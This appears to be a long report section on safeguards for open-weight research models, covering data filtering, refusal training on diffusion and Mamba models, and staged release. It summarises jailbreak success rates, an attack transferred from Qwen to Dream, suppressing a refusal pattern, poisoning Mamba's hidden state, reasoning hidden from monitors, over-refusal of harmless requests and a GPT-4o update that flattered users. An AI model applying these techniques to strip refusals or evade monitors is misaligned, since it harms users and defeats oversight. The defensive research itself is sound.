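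A study helper built on a weak chat model can still harm a teenager who asks it about starving herself, so neither kind of capability threshold protects her. Instruction tuning is therefore a more sensible trigger for refusal testing than 10²³ operations or a science score. It would exempt Parc and the base version of LLaDA but cover LLaDA's chat version, whichever parameters one counts.

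## The case for safeguards before release

A team may learn from a refusal test that its chat model gives a starving teenager tips on eating less, but the test doesn't change the model's answers. People who want safeguards built in before release argue that the team can't change those answers for everyone after release, because nobody can recall published weights.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues note that removing a model from its host can make it much less accessible, but people can keep using and sharing existing copies.

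A team that holds back its model's weights for a month can still publish them later, but once the weights are public, it can do little about a serious flaw. This is a reason to wait even if disaster is unlikely, though waiting has little value unless the team uses the time to study the model.

### Who wants safeguards first

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, call for making models harder to misuse as the first line of defence. They object that developers alone decide whether to publish weights. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more advanced systems, and suggest that in high-stakes fields some future weights might go only to verified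 users with an approved purpose.

Thinking Machines, a start-up much smaller than OpenAI but far richer than a university group, has published its approach to releasing model weights. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July but held back those of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which appeared after both releases, starts from the premise that release is irreversible. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against its misuse are ready, then chooses "the most open option the evidence supports".

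The company tested both models on weapons, hacking and ordinary harmful requests. One test paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and one of them examined how it treats vulnerable users. The company also trained versions that comply with harmful requests, to see what the models could do if someone removed their refusals. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models, so the company went ahead with the release.

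That is mostly a marginal-risk argument, backed by much better evidence than academic teams usually offer. Thinking Machines says it does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard, and its policy supports testing before release more directly than it supports refusal training. The company also sells Tinker, a service for tuning models hosted by the company, and presents such services as a useful stage before open weights. It therefore has a commercial interest in that part of the policy.

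These people write mainly about powerful models, and none of them asks every doctoral student to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who extends their view to academic releases has to show that some safeguard would prevent enough harm to be worth a small team's effort.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering changes only the training data, so a team can use it with any architecture. The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

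They trained several Transformers of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion tokens of richer material. The models differed in how much text about dangerous biology the team had removed. The filter had two stages:

1. A language model read scientific papers on risky topics and extracted specialised terms. The filter passed any document with fewer than two of these terms, which cleared about 91% of them cheaply.
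2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those that looked dangerous.

In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and threw out every document that the keywords had caught. They measured dangerous knowledge with harmless questions about subjects such as virology, because knowledge of those subjects tends to go with knowledge of weapons. One version of the test showed the model four possible answers together, while the other had it rate each answer without seeing the rest. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

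| Filter | Documents removed, first and second stage of training | Dangerous knowledge, options shown | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.42% and 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in the second stage | 8.42% and 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

General ability, measured as an average over four standard tests, hardly changed. Scores on dangerous knowledge fell to roughly the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but only about halfway there when they were shown. Part of the remaining score above that level may reflect good guessing, because a model can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On the original question set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other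 models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted when the test ended, after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. By the team's comparison, that is more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This matters for research models because most people who tune one have no interest in weapons and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

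O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The test questions and document collections they borrowed, which cover hacking and chemistry as well as biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering left several problems unsolved:

- The filtered models could use dangerous information that someone placed in the prompt. Given a passage containing the answer, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences survived further training and supplied documents together.
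- Filtering doesn't make a model unwilling to help. Earlier studies had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, while rudeness or compliance needs no special knowledge, and a model may even have to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.
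- Adding false information didn't help. The team mixed deliberately wrong biology documents into the training of some filtered models and found no convincing benefit.

The experiment also covered only one subject and used text-only Transformers that had no instruction tuning and were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues report that a different filter, applied to gpt-oss, was ineffective. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that two of the Deep Ignorance models can switch order in how fast they relearn the material, even though the excluded data stays the same. Missing information therefore can't fully explain their resistance, and a team with a new architecture shouldn't assume that its filtered model will resist relearning for as long.

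Newer methods try to remove less useful text or make the removed knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and interrupted normal pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model protected by filtering alone did. Two researchers at a Swiss university did this work, so academics can do research on such safeguards.

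### Evo 2

Evo 2 is the best example of a team filtering the training data for a model with a new architecture. This genome model predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia and several universities, and released versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters in February 2025. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, mixes a few attention layers with convolutions, which combine information over short, medium or long stretches of the sequence. When the model generates DNA, the long convolutions carry a running state of fixed size, as a state-space model does.

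In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. They included viruses that infect bacteria but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the model would not help anyone design a human pathogen.

The team checked the exclusion with three tests. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. Its predictions of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, although its predictions for human and bacterial proteins did. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were close to random.

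These tests measured the model as released, and Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get around the exclusion. Two later studies, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and one by a collaboration led by the data company Scale, found that people can partly recover what the exclusion was meant to remove.

The exclusion still looks worthwhile. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that Arc Institute scientists had used AI trained on DNA to create new kinds of viruses, so the possibility of misuse is no longer remote. A filter that forces anyone intent on misuse to collect data, train the model and check the results will stop some people, though not a competent laboratory.

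The Evo 2 team could also filter its training data more easily than a language-model team could. Sequence databases usually record which organism a piece of DNA came from, so the team could exclude a whole category of sequences. Web pages have no such labels, and a dangerous fact may appear in a lecture, a news story or an exam question, in any language.

### Refusal training and output filters

Filtering biology papers does not protect the teenager, because advice about eating less draws on everyday knowledge. The relevant safeguard for her is refusal training.

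Refusal training can make a model turn down harmless questions and weaken its other skills. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage to those skills. Beam's developers trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, then used both to teach the final model. This method is too elaborate for most small teams, but it shows that developers still treat the conflict between safety and ability as a practical problem.

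The same report shows that the word "filtering" can mislead. Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text, but left detection of specific harms for future models. Data described as filtered in a release note may therefore still include material about weapons.

Refusals mainly protect people who use a model as released. Others can remove them by fine-tuning the model, and the usual methods for training refusals don't automatically work on diffusion models.

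An output filter is a second model that checks each answer or image and blocks the harmful ones. A small team can add one without retraining anything. The safety classifier that the Apertus team used as a judge could filter text, though it would roughly double the memory needed to run a model of LLaDA's size. The filter also works regardless of how the main model generates text, so it can check a diffusion model's answer like any other, provided the software waits until all the blanks are filled.

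Casper and colleagues consider tools like this filter very valuable to release alongside open weights, even though anyone can delete them. A well-meaning company is more likely to download the weights, write its own software and never install the filter than to delete it. A team releasing a model can reduce that risk by switching the filter on by default in its example code, which many users will copy.

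### Chameleon and the missing images

Another option is to withhold part of the system, as Meta did in June 2024 with its unified multimodal model Chameleon. Meta announced in *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) that it would publish only "key components", under a research-only licence. The released models accepted text and images but produced only text. Meta described them as safety-tuned and said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time".

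Outside researchers restored the image output the following month. In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) did this with about four chip-hours of training, which would cost about $8 at $2 an hour. They published the result with a notice that they had not trained its image generation for safety, and asked users to be careful. Their stated purpose was to give researchers a model that could mix text and pictures, and nothing in their paper suggests that they meant harm.

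The safeguard failed because Meta withheld Chameleon's image generation but published the network that had learned it. Meta had trained the model on images and text together, so much of its ability to generate images was in the shared weights.

Withholding image generation works better when a model has a separate image generator, because the team can keep the generator and release the rest. Outsiders can attach another generator, but most of the skill then comes from a model they already had. MMaDA uses one network for text and images, so withholding its image output would probably protect people about as poorly as Meta's approach did. A team that hopes to withhold image generation needs to decide this when it chooses the architecture.

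Teams can also publish only the base model and withhold the chat version. Other people can do their own instruction tuning, but for a model like LLaDA that is much more work than four chip-hours. Withholding the chat version may be the most sensible choice for a group that has no time to teach refusals, and it takes no extra effort.

### Gates and stages

Meta (2024) required Hugging Face users to accept its research licence and an acceptable use policy before they could download Chameleon. A copy of the 30-billion-parameter version is also on the site under another account, on a page that shows no such requirement. One person with the files can get around this kind of safeguard for everyone by reposting them, and a small team is unlikely to look for copies.

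An access gate is more useful for keeping in touch with users than for keeping people out, and keeping in touch is one of the Apertus team's reasons for having one. A gate that approves requests automatically takes minutes to set up. If a team reviews each request, someone has to keep doing it after the paper is out, and researchers without a well-known employer may wait longest.

Thinking Machines describes a staged release that begins with a limited group using the model on the developer's machines, continues with monitored public access, and may end with open weights. Outsiders can also tune a hosted model without receiving its weights. While the model is hosted, the developer can still repair it or shut it off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

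*The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) makes a related argument about biological models. It recommends that evaluators use the embargo period, before a model spreads, to assess both what the model can already do and what it could gain from additional data.

A staged release works only if someone studies what happens at each stage. A university group that puts up a demonstration, reads none of the conversations and publishes the weights three months later has delayed its paper's impact for nothing. If it does read them, it has to protect users' privacy. Once the weights are public, the group loses control of the model completely, whether or not it staged the release.

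### What a university can afford

The objection that requiring safeguards suits companies but would stop universities from publishing is partly right, mainly for measures that a team must take before or during pretraining. The rough figures below are for a team training a model like LLaDA, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Safeguard | Latest time to decide | Rough cost, apart from staff time |
|---|---|---|
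| Filtering dangerous text | Before pretraining | $2,000 to $24,000 |
| Keeping image generation in a separate part | Before pretraining | Little, but it limits the choice of architecture |
| Refusal training | After pretraining | About 1% more instruction tuning |
| Output filter | Just before release | Little for the team, more memory for users |
| Automatic gate | Just before release | Nothing |
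| Three months of hosted access on one chip | Just before release | About $4,300 |

The range for filtering comes from two ways of counting. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their two-stage filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model, and 0.83% of LLaDA's $260,000 is about $2,000. But the filtering run occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, for 550 billion tokens. Scaling that up to LLaDA's 2.3 trillion tokens gives

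2,880 × 2.3 / 0.55 ≈ 12,000 chip-hours

which would cost $24,000. Most of the chips' capacity must have gone unused, so a better-organised team should get closer to the lower figure. The filtering code is public. A team working in Chinese and English would still need new keywords and examples.

Checking what the filter did is harder to afford. O'Brien and colleagues could compare filtered models with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, but Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA only once, and a second run would have doubled the cost of training. They could have compared two much smaller models instead, though the result might not have held for the full-size model.

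For a general chat model as weak as LLaDA, though, spending even $2,000 to remove dangerous biology from the training data would add very little safety, because stronger models are already available. The spending makes more sense for a genome model, or for a language model close to the best open ones. A team that converts an existing model can't filter what the parent model has learned. Dream's developers could have screened their own training text but not Qwen's, so their main choice was which parent to use.

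Specialised teams can at least count the risky material in their data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a genome model for viruses, reports that only 0.2% of the viruses in its training set infect humans and that four are on an official American list of bioterrorism agents. It concludes that the risk was low and explains why. The count can't have taken much work, and it gives anyone who disagrees figures to argue with.

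Most of the safeguards that would help a teenage user are added after pretraining, and a team with LLaDA's budget can afford them. Such a team has little excuse for publishing a chat model with no refusal training, no output filter and unrestricted downloads. A student working alone could publish only the base model, restrict access to the chat version, or wait until someone has time to add refusals. The harder problem is technical, because a team that does refusal training needs to know that it works on an architecture it wasn't designed for.

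## Whether safety training works on diffusion and state-space language models

A team releasing a diffusion or state-space model has little excuse for skipping refusal training if the usual method works on it, but a better case for leaving the job to safety researchers if it doesn't. Researchers have run enough experiments on diffusion models to give a fairly clear answer about whether it works, but very few on state-space models.

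### What LLaDA and Dream already refuse

LLaDA's developers didn't report training the model to refuse requests, but its chat version refuses most openly harmful ones. *Beyond Token Positions* reports that the base version gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set of openly harmful requests, and the chat version to 1.3%. For Dream, the figures were 66.5% and 1.9%. Instruction tuning evidently taught both models to refuse, whether or not their developers intended it.

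The models probably learned to refuse from the example answers in their instruction data. On StrongREJECT, 97% of LLaDA's safe answers followed one pattern, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". The wording resembles a commercial chatbot's, and most of LLaDA's instruction pairs were synthetic. Dream's low rate would make sense if Ye and colleagues kept Tulu 3's examples of declined requests.

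But 1.3% makes the model look safer than most of these results do. On plain requests from HarmBench, the same chat model gave unsafe answers 28.8% of the time in *Beyond Token Positions*, 14.6% in *A2D*, and 22% in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026). On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, *Beyond Token Positions* reports 1% and He and colleagues report 15%. The studies generated and judged the answers differently, so a team could truthfully report anything from 1% to 29% for LLaDA, depending on the test set and the judge.

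### Why the opening words matter so much

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training makes a left-to-right model's refusals depend so heavily on their first few words.

When a model trains on an example refusal, each token adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The resulting push on that token's score is

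1 − p

Before safety training, a model that would comply with a harmful request gives "I'm sorry" a very low probability. Training on a refusal pushes up each word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If p is 0.02 for the opening, the push is 0.98. Ten words later, even a model with no safety training can predict how the refusal continues, so p might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. Training therefore changes the opening much more than the later words. The model learns to start a refusal but gets little training in returning to one after it has begun to comply.

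Lyu and colleagues measured p in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions with both refusals and harmful answers. p rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5, which they consider high for open-ended text. Their theorem assumes that p gets close to 1. At 0.5 the push has only halved, so training probably changes the later words more than the theorem implies, though still less than it changes the first few.

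Standard safety training isn't fully reliable on ordinary Transformers either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals into Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The goals were refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability and stayed easy to correct. No method achieved all three goals, so it would be unfair to require a diffusion model to meet them all.

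### When the blanks can fill in any order

A diffusion model trains on refusals with a random share of the words masked. Any part of the refusal can be masked, so how much the model learns depends on the amount of visible text rather than on position. With nine words in ten masked, the model has little to go on except the request, and training changes it a lot, whereas with one in ten masked, the surrounding words make the missing ones easy to predict and training changes it little. The model should therefore learn most about refusing at the early steps of generation, when nearly all the text is still masked.

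*A2D* compares the chat version of LLaDA with the base version on 150 harmful prompts. The two models' predictions differed strongly at the first few steps and then quickly converged, whether the models filled in blanks from left to right, in order of confidence, or at random. *Beyond Token Positions* shows that "sorry" and "can't" mostly appeared within the first 8% of steps. Committing one of these words early made answers safer, but doing so after about the eighth step hardly helped.

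In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the model's top guess for one of the first 16 positions. The model committed to a refusal word in only 4% of those cases, compared with 98% of the cases that ended safely. LLaDA seems to detect many of the harmful requests that it answers, but to drop the refusal before committing to it.

Position still matters in practice, because diffusion models vary the order in which they generate text less than one might expect. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, tracked the order in which LLaDA filled its blanks on 50 prompts and found that it worked roughly from left to right. Dream and MMaDA did much the same. But whoever runs the model can choose a different order, so refusals have to work in that order too.

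Researchers disagree about which positions in an answer matter most to safety. Xie and colleagues concluded that the middle of LLaDA's answer mattered more than the opening. *Beyond Token Positions* reports the opposite. In one of its experiments, the researchers fixed a short refusal in place before generation began and let the base version of LLaDA fill in the rest. Unsafe answers fell from 86.3% to 7.7% when the refusal was at the start, to 35.5% when it was halfway through, and to 41.9% when it was three-quarters of the way through.

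The two studies used different test questions and answer lengths. More importantly, Xie and colleagues tried one kind of phrase at the start and another kind in the middle, so the wording may explain their result. *Beyond Token Positions* used the same phrase at every position, which makes it the better test.

### Training a diffusion model to refuse

Xie and colleagues' training method, MOSA, works well even if they are wrong about the middle of the answer. It rewards LLaDA for giving a high probability to a refusal sentence between the 20th and 60th tokens of its answer, and a low probability to a harmful continuation there. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The refusal sentence ends with an end-of-text marker, so an answer that starts badly should stop soon.

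MOSA's developers tested it against eight attacks, using their own judge to identify harmful answers. The original LLaDA gave harmful answers 64% to 80% of the time, depending on the attack and the question set. Applying the same training to the opening words reduced this to between 22% and 36%, while MOSA reduced it to between 4% and 15%. MOSA also lowered LLaDA's scores by 1.5 points on GSM8K, 0.5 on MMLU and 2.4 on a coding test. However, MOSA trained the model only on harmful questions, and none of these tests measured whether it began refusing harmless ones.

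Training on 3,000 questions took 12 minutes on two data-centre chips, which would cost less than a dollar at $2 per chip-hour. A team that has trained an 8-billion-parameter model should be able to afford that.

*A2D*, short for "any-order, any-step defence", describes a method that doesn't favour any position. It blanks out a random share of an example answer and minimises

−Σ log p(tᵢ | q, v)

where q is the request, v the words still visible, and tᵢ the target for each blank i. In an acceptable answer, the target is the original word. In a harmful answer, every target is the end-of-text marker. The model thus learns to stop wherever harmful text begins to appear, however much of the answer is already there. This is ordinary diffusion training with one change to the targets, so a team could add it to existing code fairly easily.

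*A2D* compares this method with three others, each applied to the finished chat model. The table shows the results for LLaDA. "Plain requests" are HarmBench prompts with no attempt to get around refusals. The next column averages the results for plain requests and four attacks.

| Training added to LLaDA | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, plain requests and attacks | General ability | Maths and science | Code |
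|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 60.2% | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 |
| Example refusals | 5.0% | 51.5% | 66.2 | 37.0 | 29.8 |
| Helpful answers to safe requests | 44.0% | 59.3% | 65.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| Preference training on safety data | 2.5% | 21.6% | 66.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| A2D | 2.1% | 6.8% | 66.2 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

Results on plain requests matter most to a release team, since refusals mainly protect ordinary users. Training on example refusals cut harmful answers to these requests by about two-thirds, and preference training, as the Renmin group adapted it for diffusion, nearly matched A2D. A2D's big advantage was against deliberate attacks. A small team can therefore use one of these standard methods and expect it to help ordinary users.

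Researchers still have to test the result of safety training. On LLaDA 1.5, the same preference training barely changed the response rate to plain requests, from 12.7% to 11.0%, while training on example refusals lowered it to 7.1%. Results also varied with answer length. Under one attack, with 256-token answers, the version of LLaDA 1.5 trained on example refusals did worse than the version without that training.

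Training on helpful answers alone had the most worrying effect. It tripled LLaDA's rate of harmful answers to plain requests and raised Dream's from 0.2% to 31.5%, even though none of the training examples was harmful. A company that tunes a diffusion model on its own customer-service conversations could do the same damage without noticing, so the releasing team should warn people to repeat the refusal test after any tuning.

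A2D also made LLaDA refuse more harmless requests. On 70 long requests that sound harmful but aren't, LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1% with A2D, and to 25.7% with training on example refusals. Dream complied with only 14.3% of these requests before any extra training, so some of its apparent safety is excessive caution.

An A2D refusal may also consist only of an end-of-text marker. If a teenager asks about starving herself, an empty reply is better than tips on eating less, but much worse than one that points her towards help. A release team would do well to include some properly written refusals for requests about self-harm.

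Testing different fill orders is also worthwhile. One attack on LLaDA succeeded between 71% and 77% of the time under five different orders, and A2D reduced this to between 9% and 23%. The same attack on the original Dream succeeded only 0.6% of the time when the model filled the blanks from right to left, but this was because it mostly produced end-of-text markers, not because it had become safer.

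### Safety gained and lost during generation

Because LLaDA often starts towards a refusal and then drops it, changing how the model generates text can help without retraining. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to LLaDA's usual rule of keeping its highest-confidence predictions. Under this rule, compliant text can be chosen over a refusal with slightly lower confidence.

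Choosing at random which predictions to keep reduced harmful answers on one set of attack prompts from 24.0% to 20.7%, but it also cut LLaDA's score on the GSM8K maths test from 74.7% to 63.9%, far too large a loss for that gain in safety. DiffuGuard therefore adds some randomness in the early steps, which mostly determine whether the answer is safe, and phases it out in later steps. It also checks the first block of text for signs that an attack has distorted how the model processes the request, and regenerates part of that block if necessary. With both measures, LLaDA scored 71.7% on GSM8K.

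Li and colleagues tested four diffusion models on six sets of attacks, and DiffuGuard lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 47.9% to 27.8%. Their headline figure of 14.7% comes from combining DiffuGuard with a written safety reminder in the prompt. On LLaDA, the reminder alone (30.4%) did slightly better than DiffuGuard alone (31.1%). On Dream, the reminder made almost no difference, while DiffuGuard cut the rate from 34.9% to 7.6%. Without either defense, MMaDA had the highest rate of the four models, at 62.7%.

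*Beyond Token Positions* proposes the gentler change of committing a refusal word early if it stays prominent for three steps in a row. Unsafe answers to plain HarmBench requests fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, with almost no loss in maths performance.

Both methods, like an output filter, leave the weights unchanged, so they protect only people whose software includes them. A company that chooses a diffusion model for its speed and writes its own generation code would probably leave out both methods.

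### Whether diffusion itself makes a model safer

He and colleagues argue that diffusion gives models some natural protection. They noticed that under attack, LLaDA 1.5 sometimes began to comply and then corrected itself at later steps. They model this by assuming that each step shrinks the probability of an unsafe answer by some factor:

D(next step) ≤ α · D(this step), with α below 1

If α were 0.9 at every step, 32 steps would leave about 3% of the original probability. This assumption fits some of their measurements, but they don't prove that diffusion models behave this way. They also count an unfinished answer as safe if it contains phrases typical of refusals, which is a crude check.

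Three attacks designed for left-to-right models worked less well on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream than on GPT-4o. A fourth attack succeeded on LLaDA 1.5 only 16% of the time, against about 50% in published results for Llama-3-8B. But the protection largely disappeared when harmful requests came in certain contexts. In those contexts, LLaDA gave harmful answers on JailbreakBench 86% of the time and Dream 33%. Gemini Diffusion, a closed model from Google, failed on five of ten prompts, but ten prompts are too few to estimate its true failure rate reliably.

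The *A2D* results look much less encouraging for diffusion models. The two studies tested the same chat model on HarmBench and used two of the same attacks, labelled A and B here.

| LLaDA 8B Instruct | He and colleagues | *A2D* |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 22% | 14.6% |
| Harmful answers, attack A | 33% | 77.5% |
| Harmful answers, attack B | 44% | 56.5% |

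Answer length probably explains part of the gap. *A2D* found that attacks on the original chat models succeeded less often when answers were shorter, and a model limited to 128 tokens has less room to say anything harmful. But length can't explain the whole gap, because plain requests produced fewer harmful answers in the study with longer answers. Differences in the judges and in the effort put into each attack could also matter.

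Neither study can show that diffusion is safer than left-to-right generation, because GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B differ from LLaDA in size, training data and safety training. A fair test would train a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same data and the same refusal examples, then compare them at several answer lengths. Nie and colleagues have already trained pairs of base models on identical data to compare their abilities, so they could run this test with less extra work than most groups.

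When a diffusion model is converted from an autoregressive one, the two may not be separate cases for safety training. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that Dream and Qwen2.5 rely on many of the same internal components to refuse requests. An attack developed using only Qwen2.5 raised Dream's rate of harmful answers from 1.9% to 73.2%. If Dream started from a Qwen checkpoint without post-training, as its reported training suggests, it may have inherited Qwen's ability to recognise harmful requests and learned to refuse them during instruction tuning. Either way, a team that converts a model should assume that the parent's known weaknesses still apply.

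Until someone runs a fair comparison, a team shouldn't claim in a release note that its model is safer because it uses diffusion.

### Mamba, RWKV and hybrid models

The equivalent experiment for state-space models would apply the same refusal training to a Transformer and a Mamba model pretrained on the same data. Three arXiv searches found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. The searches were for comparisons of Mamba or RWKV with Transformers, refusal in hybrid models, and RWKV on HarmBench.

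The best available evidence is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, where Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested finished models of several kinds. The table shows how often each answered harmful requests before any intervention.

| Model | Type | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | State-space | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 2.5% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 3.0% |
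| Zamba2 7B | Mamba and attention | 8.9% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 26.5% |

The developers used different data and safety training, so the table can't show which architecture learns refusals best. It does show that a state-space model can refuse as well as a good Transformer. The two Mamba models differ more in how well they refuse than Llama and Falcon-Mamba do, which suggests that training matters more than architecture.

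Bosco and Srinivasan also studied how the models refuse. In a Transformer, a single pattern of internal activity largely controls whether the model declines. They took this pattern from Llama and mapped it into Falcon-Mamba's internal coordinates using only a rotation, which can turn a pattern but not reshape it. Suppressing the mapped pattern raised Falcon-Mamba's rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, while suppressing a random pattern gave a rate of 9.0%. The two models therefore seem to represent refusal in much the same way, although their architectures process earlier text by entirely different means.

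The result was also strong for the Mamba layers of Zamba2, where the real pattern raised harmful answers from 8.9% to 93.3%, compared with 22.8% for a random pattern. It was less convincing for RWKV-6, where the real pattern raised harmful answers from 3.0% to 54.7%, but a random pattern alone raised them to 32.3%.

Safety tools that read a model's internal activity can therefore probably move to a new architecture, but someone has to find the right place to read it. In every architecture Bosco and Srinivasan tested, that place was a layer's output before the model adds it to the running total from earlier layers. Their safeguard, which detects a harmful request and then strengthens the refusal pattern, cut one attack's success on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. They acknowledge that returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires works just as well. That simpler version is the better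 choice for a small team, though it refused 47.5% of the requests in a difficult set of harmless ones.

Memory is a more specific worry, because a state-space model's state has a fixed size. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that certain inputs make Mamba lose information from earlier in the prompt. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's average score on questions about earlier text fell from 0.24 to about 0.09. Pythia, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same data, showed no such drop, but it started at only 0.03, so it had little room to fall. A stronger Transformer stayed above 0.98 throughout, but unlike Mamba, it had been instruction-tuned.

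Le Mercier and colleagues tested recall, not refusal, but they point out that a model could forget safety instructions in the same way. The danger is greatest for a product whose only safeguards are a few lines at the top of the prompt. Refusals trained into the weights don't depend on remembering those lines, although the model must still remember what the user asked for. Bosco and Srinivasan offer some reassurance about this, because their detector still recognised harmful requests in Falcon-Mamba after they added 256 sentences to the requests.

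A team releasing a state-space chat model can reasonably use standard safety training, since the model generates its answer from left to right, as a transformer does, and seems to represent refusal in a similar way. The team should run the refusal test on long prompts as well as short ones.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some new architectures could weaken oversight even if models built on them refuse every harmful request. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

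Some architectures move a model's reasoning out of words, so a monitor may see only the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing line of research in which a model carries its intermediate steps as lists of numbers, because this takes less computing than writing sentences. Other designs run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word.

Being new isn't enough to put LLaDA and Mamba in this group. Mamba models and diffusion models such as LLaDA can write out their reasoning as Transformers do, and MMaDA's developers trained their diffusion model on written reasoning. But a diffusion model can fill in its blanks in any order, so it might settle the answer first and then write the reasoning around it. This would be visible in the intermediate steps but not in the finished text, so a team that advertises a diffusion model's reasoning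 should publish code for saving those steps.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail in ordinary models too, so new architectures alone shouldn't be blamed for this weakness. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. A model might not write out its reasoning at all, or it might write it in a code that the monitor can't read. A separate AI system might still recover something readable from the model's output.

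Some reasoning in hidden states can also be monitored. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites a 2026 experiment by Ramjee on a model with a planted flaw. Ramjee could detect bad reasoning from the model's internal states even when the output looked fine. However, a planted flaw is much easier to find than one nobody expected.

How much this should worry a release team depends on what its model can do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* accepts hidden reasoning on tasks that aren't dangerous. If tests show that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even with hidden reasoning, its safety case doesn't have to rely on a monitor. An 8-billion-parameter research model of LLaDA's strength would easily pass such tests.

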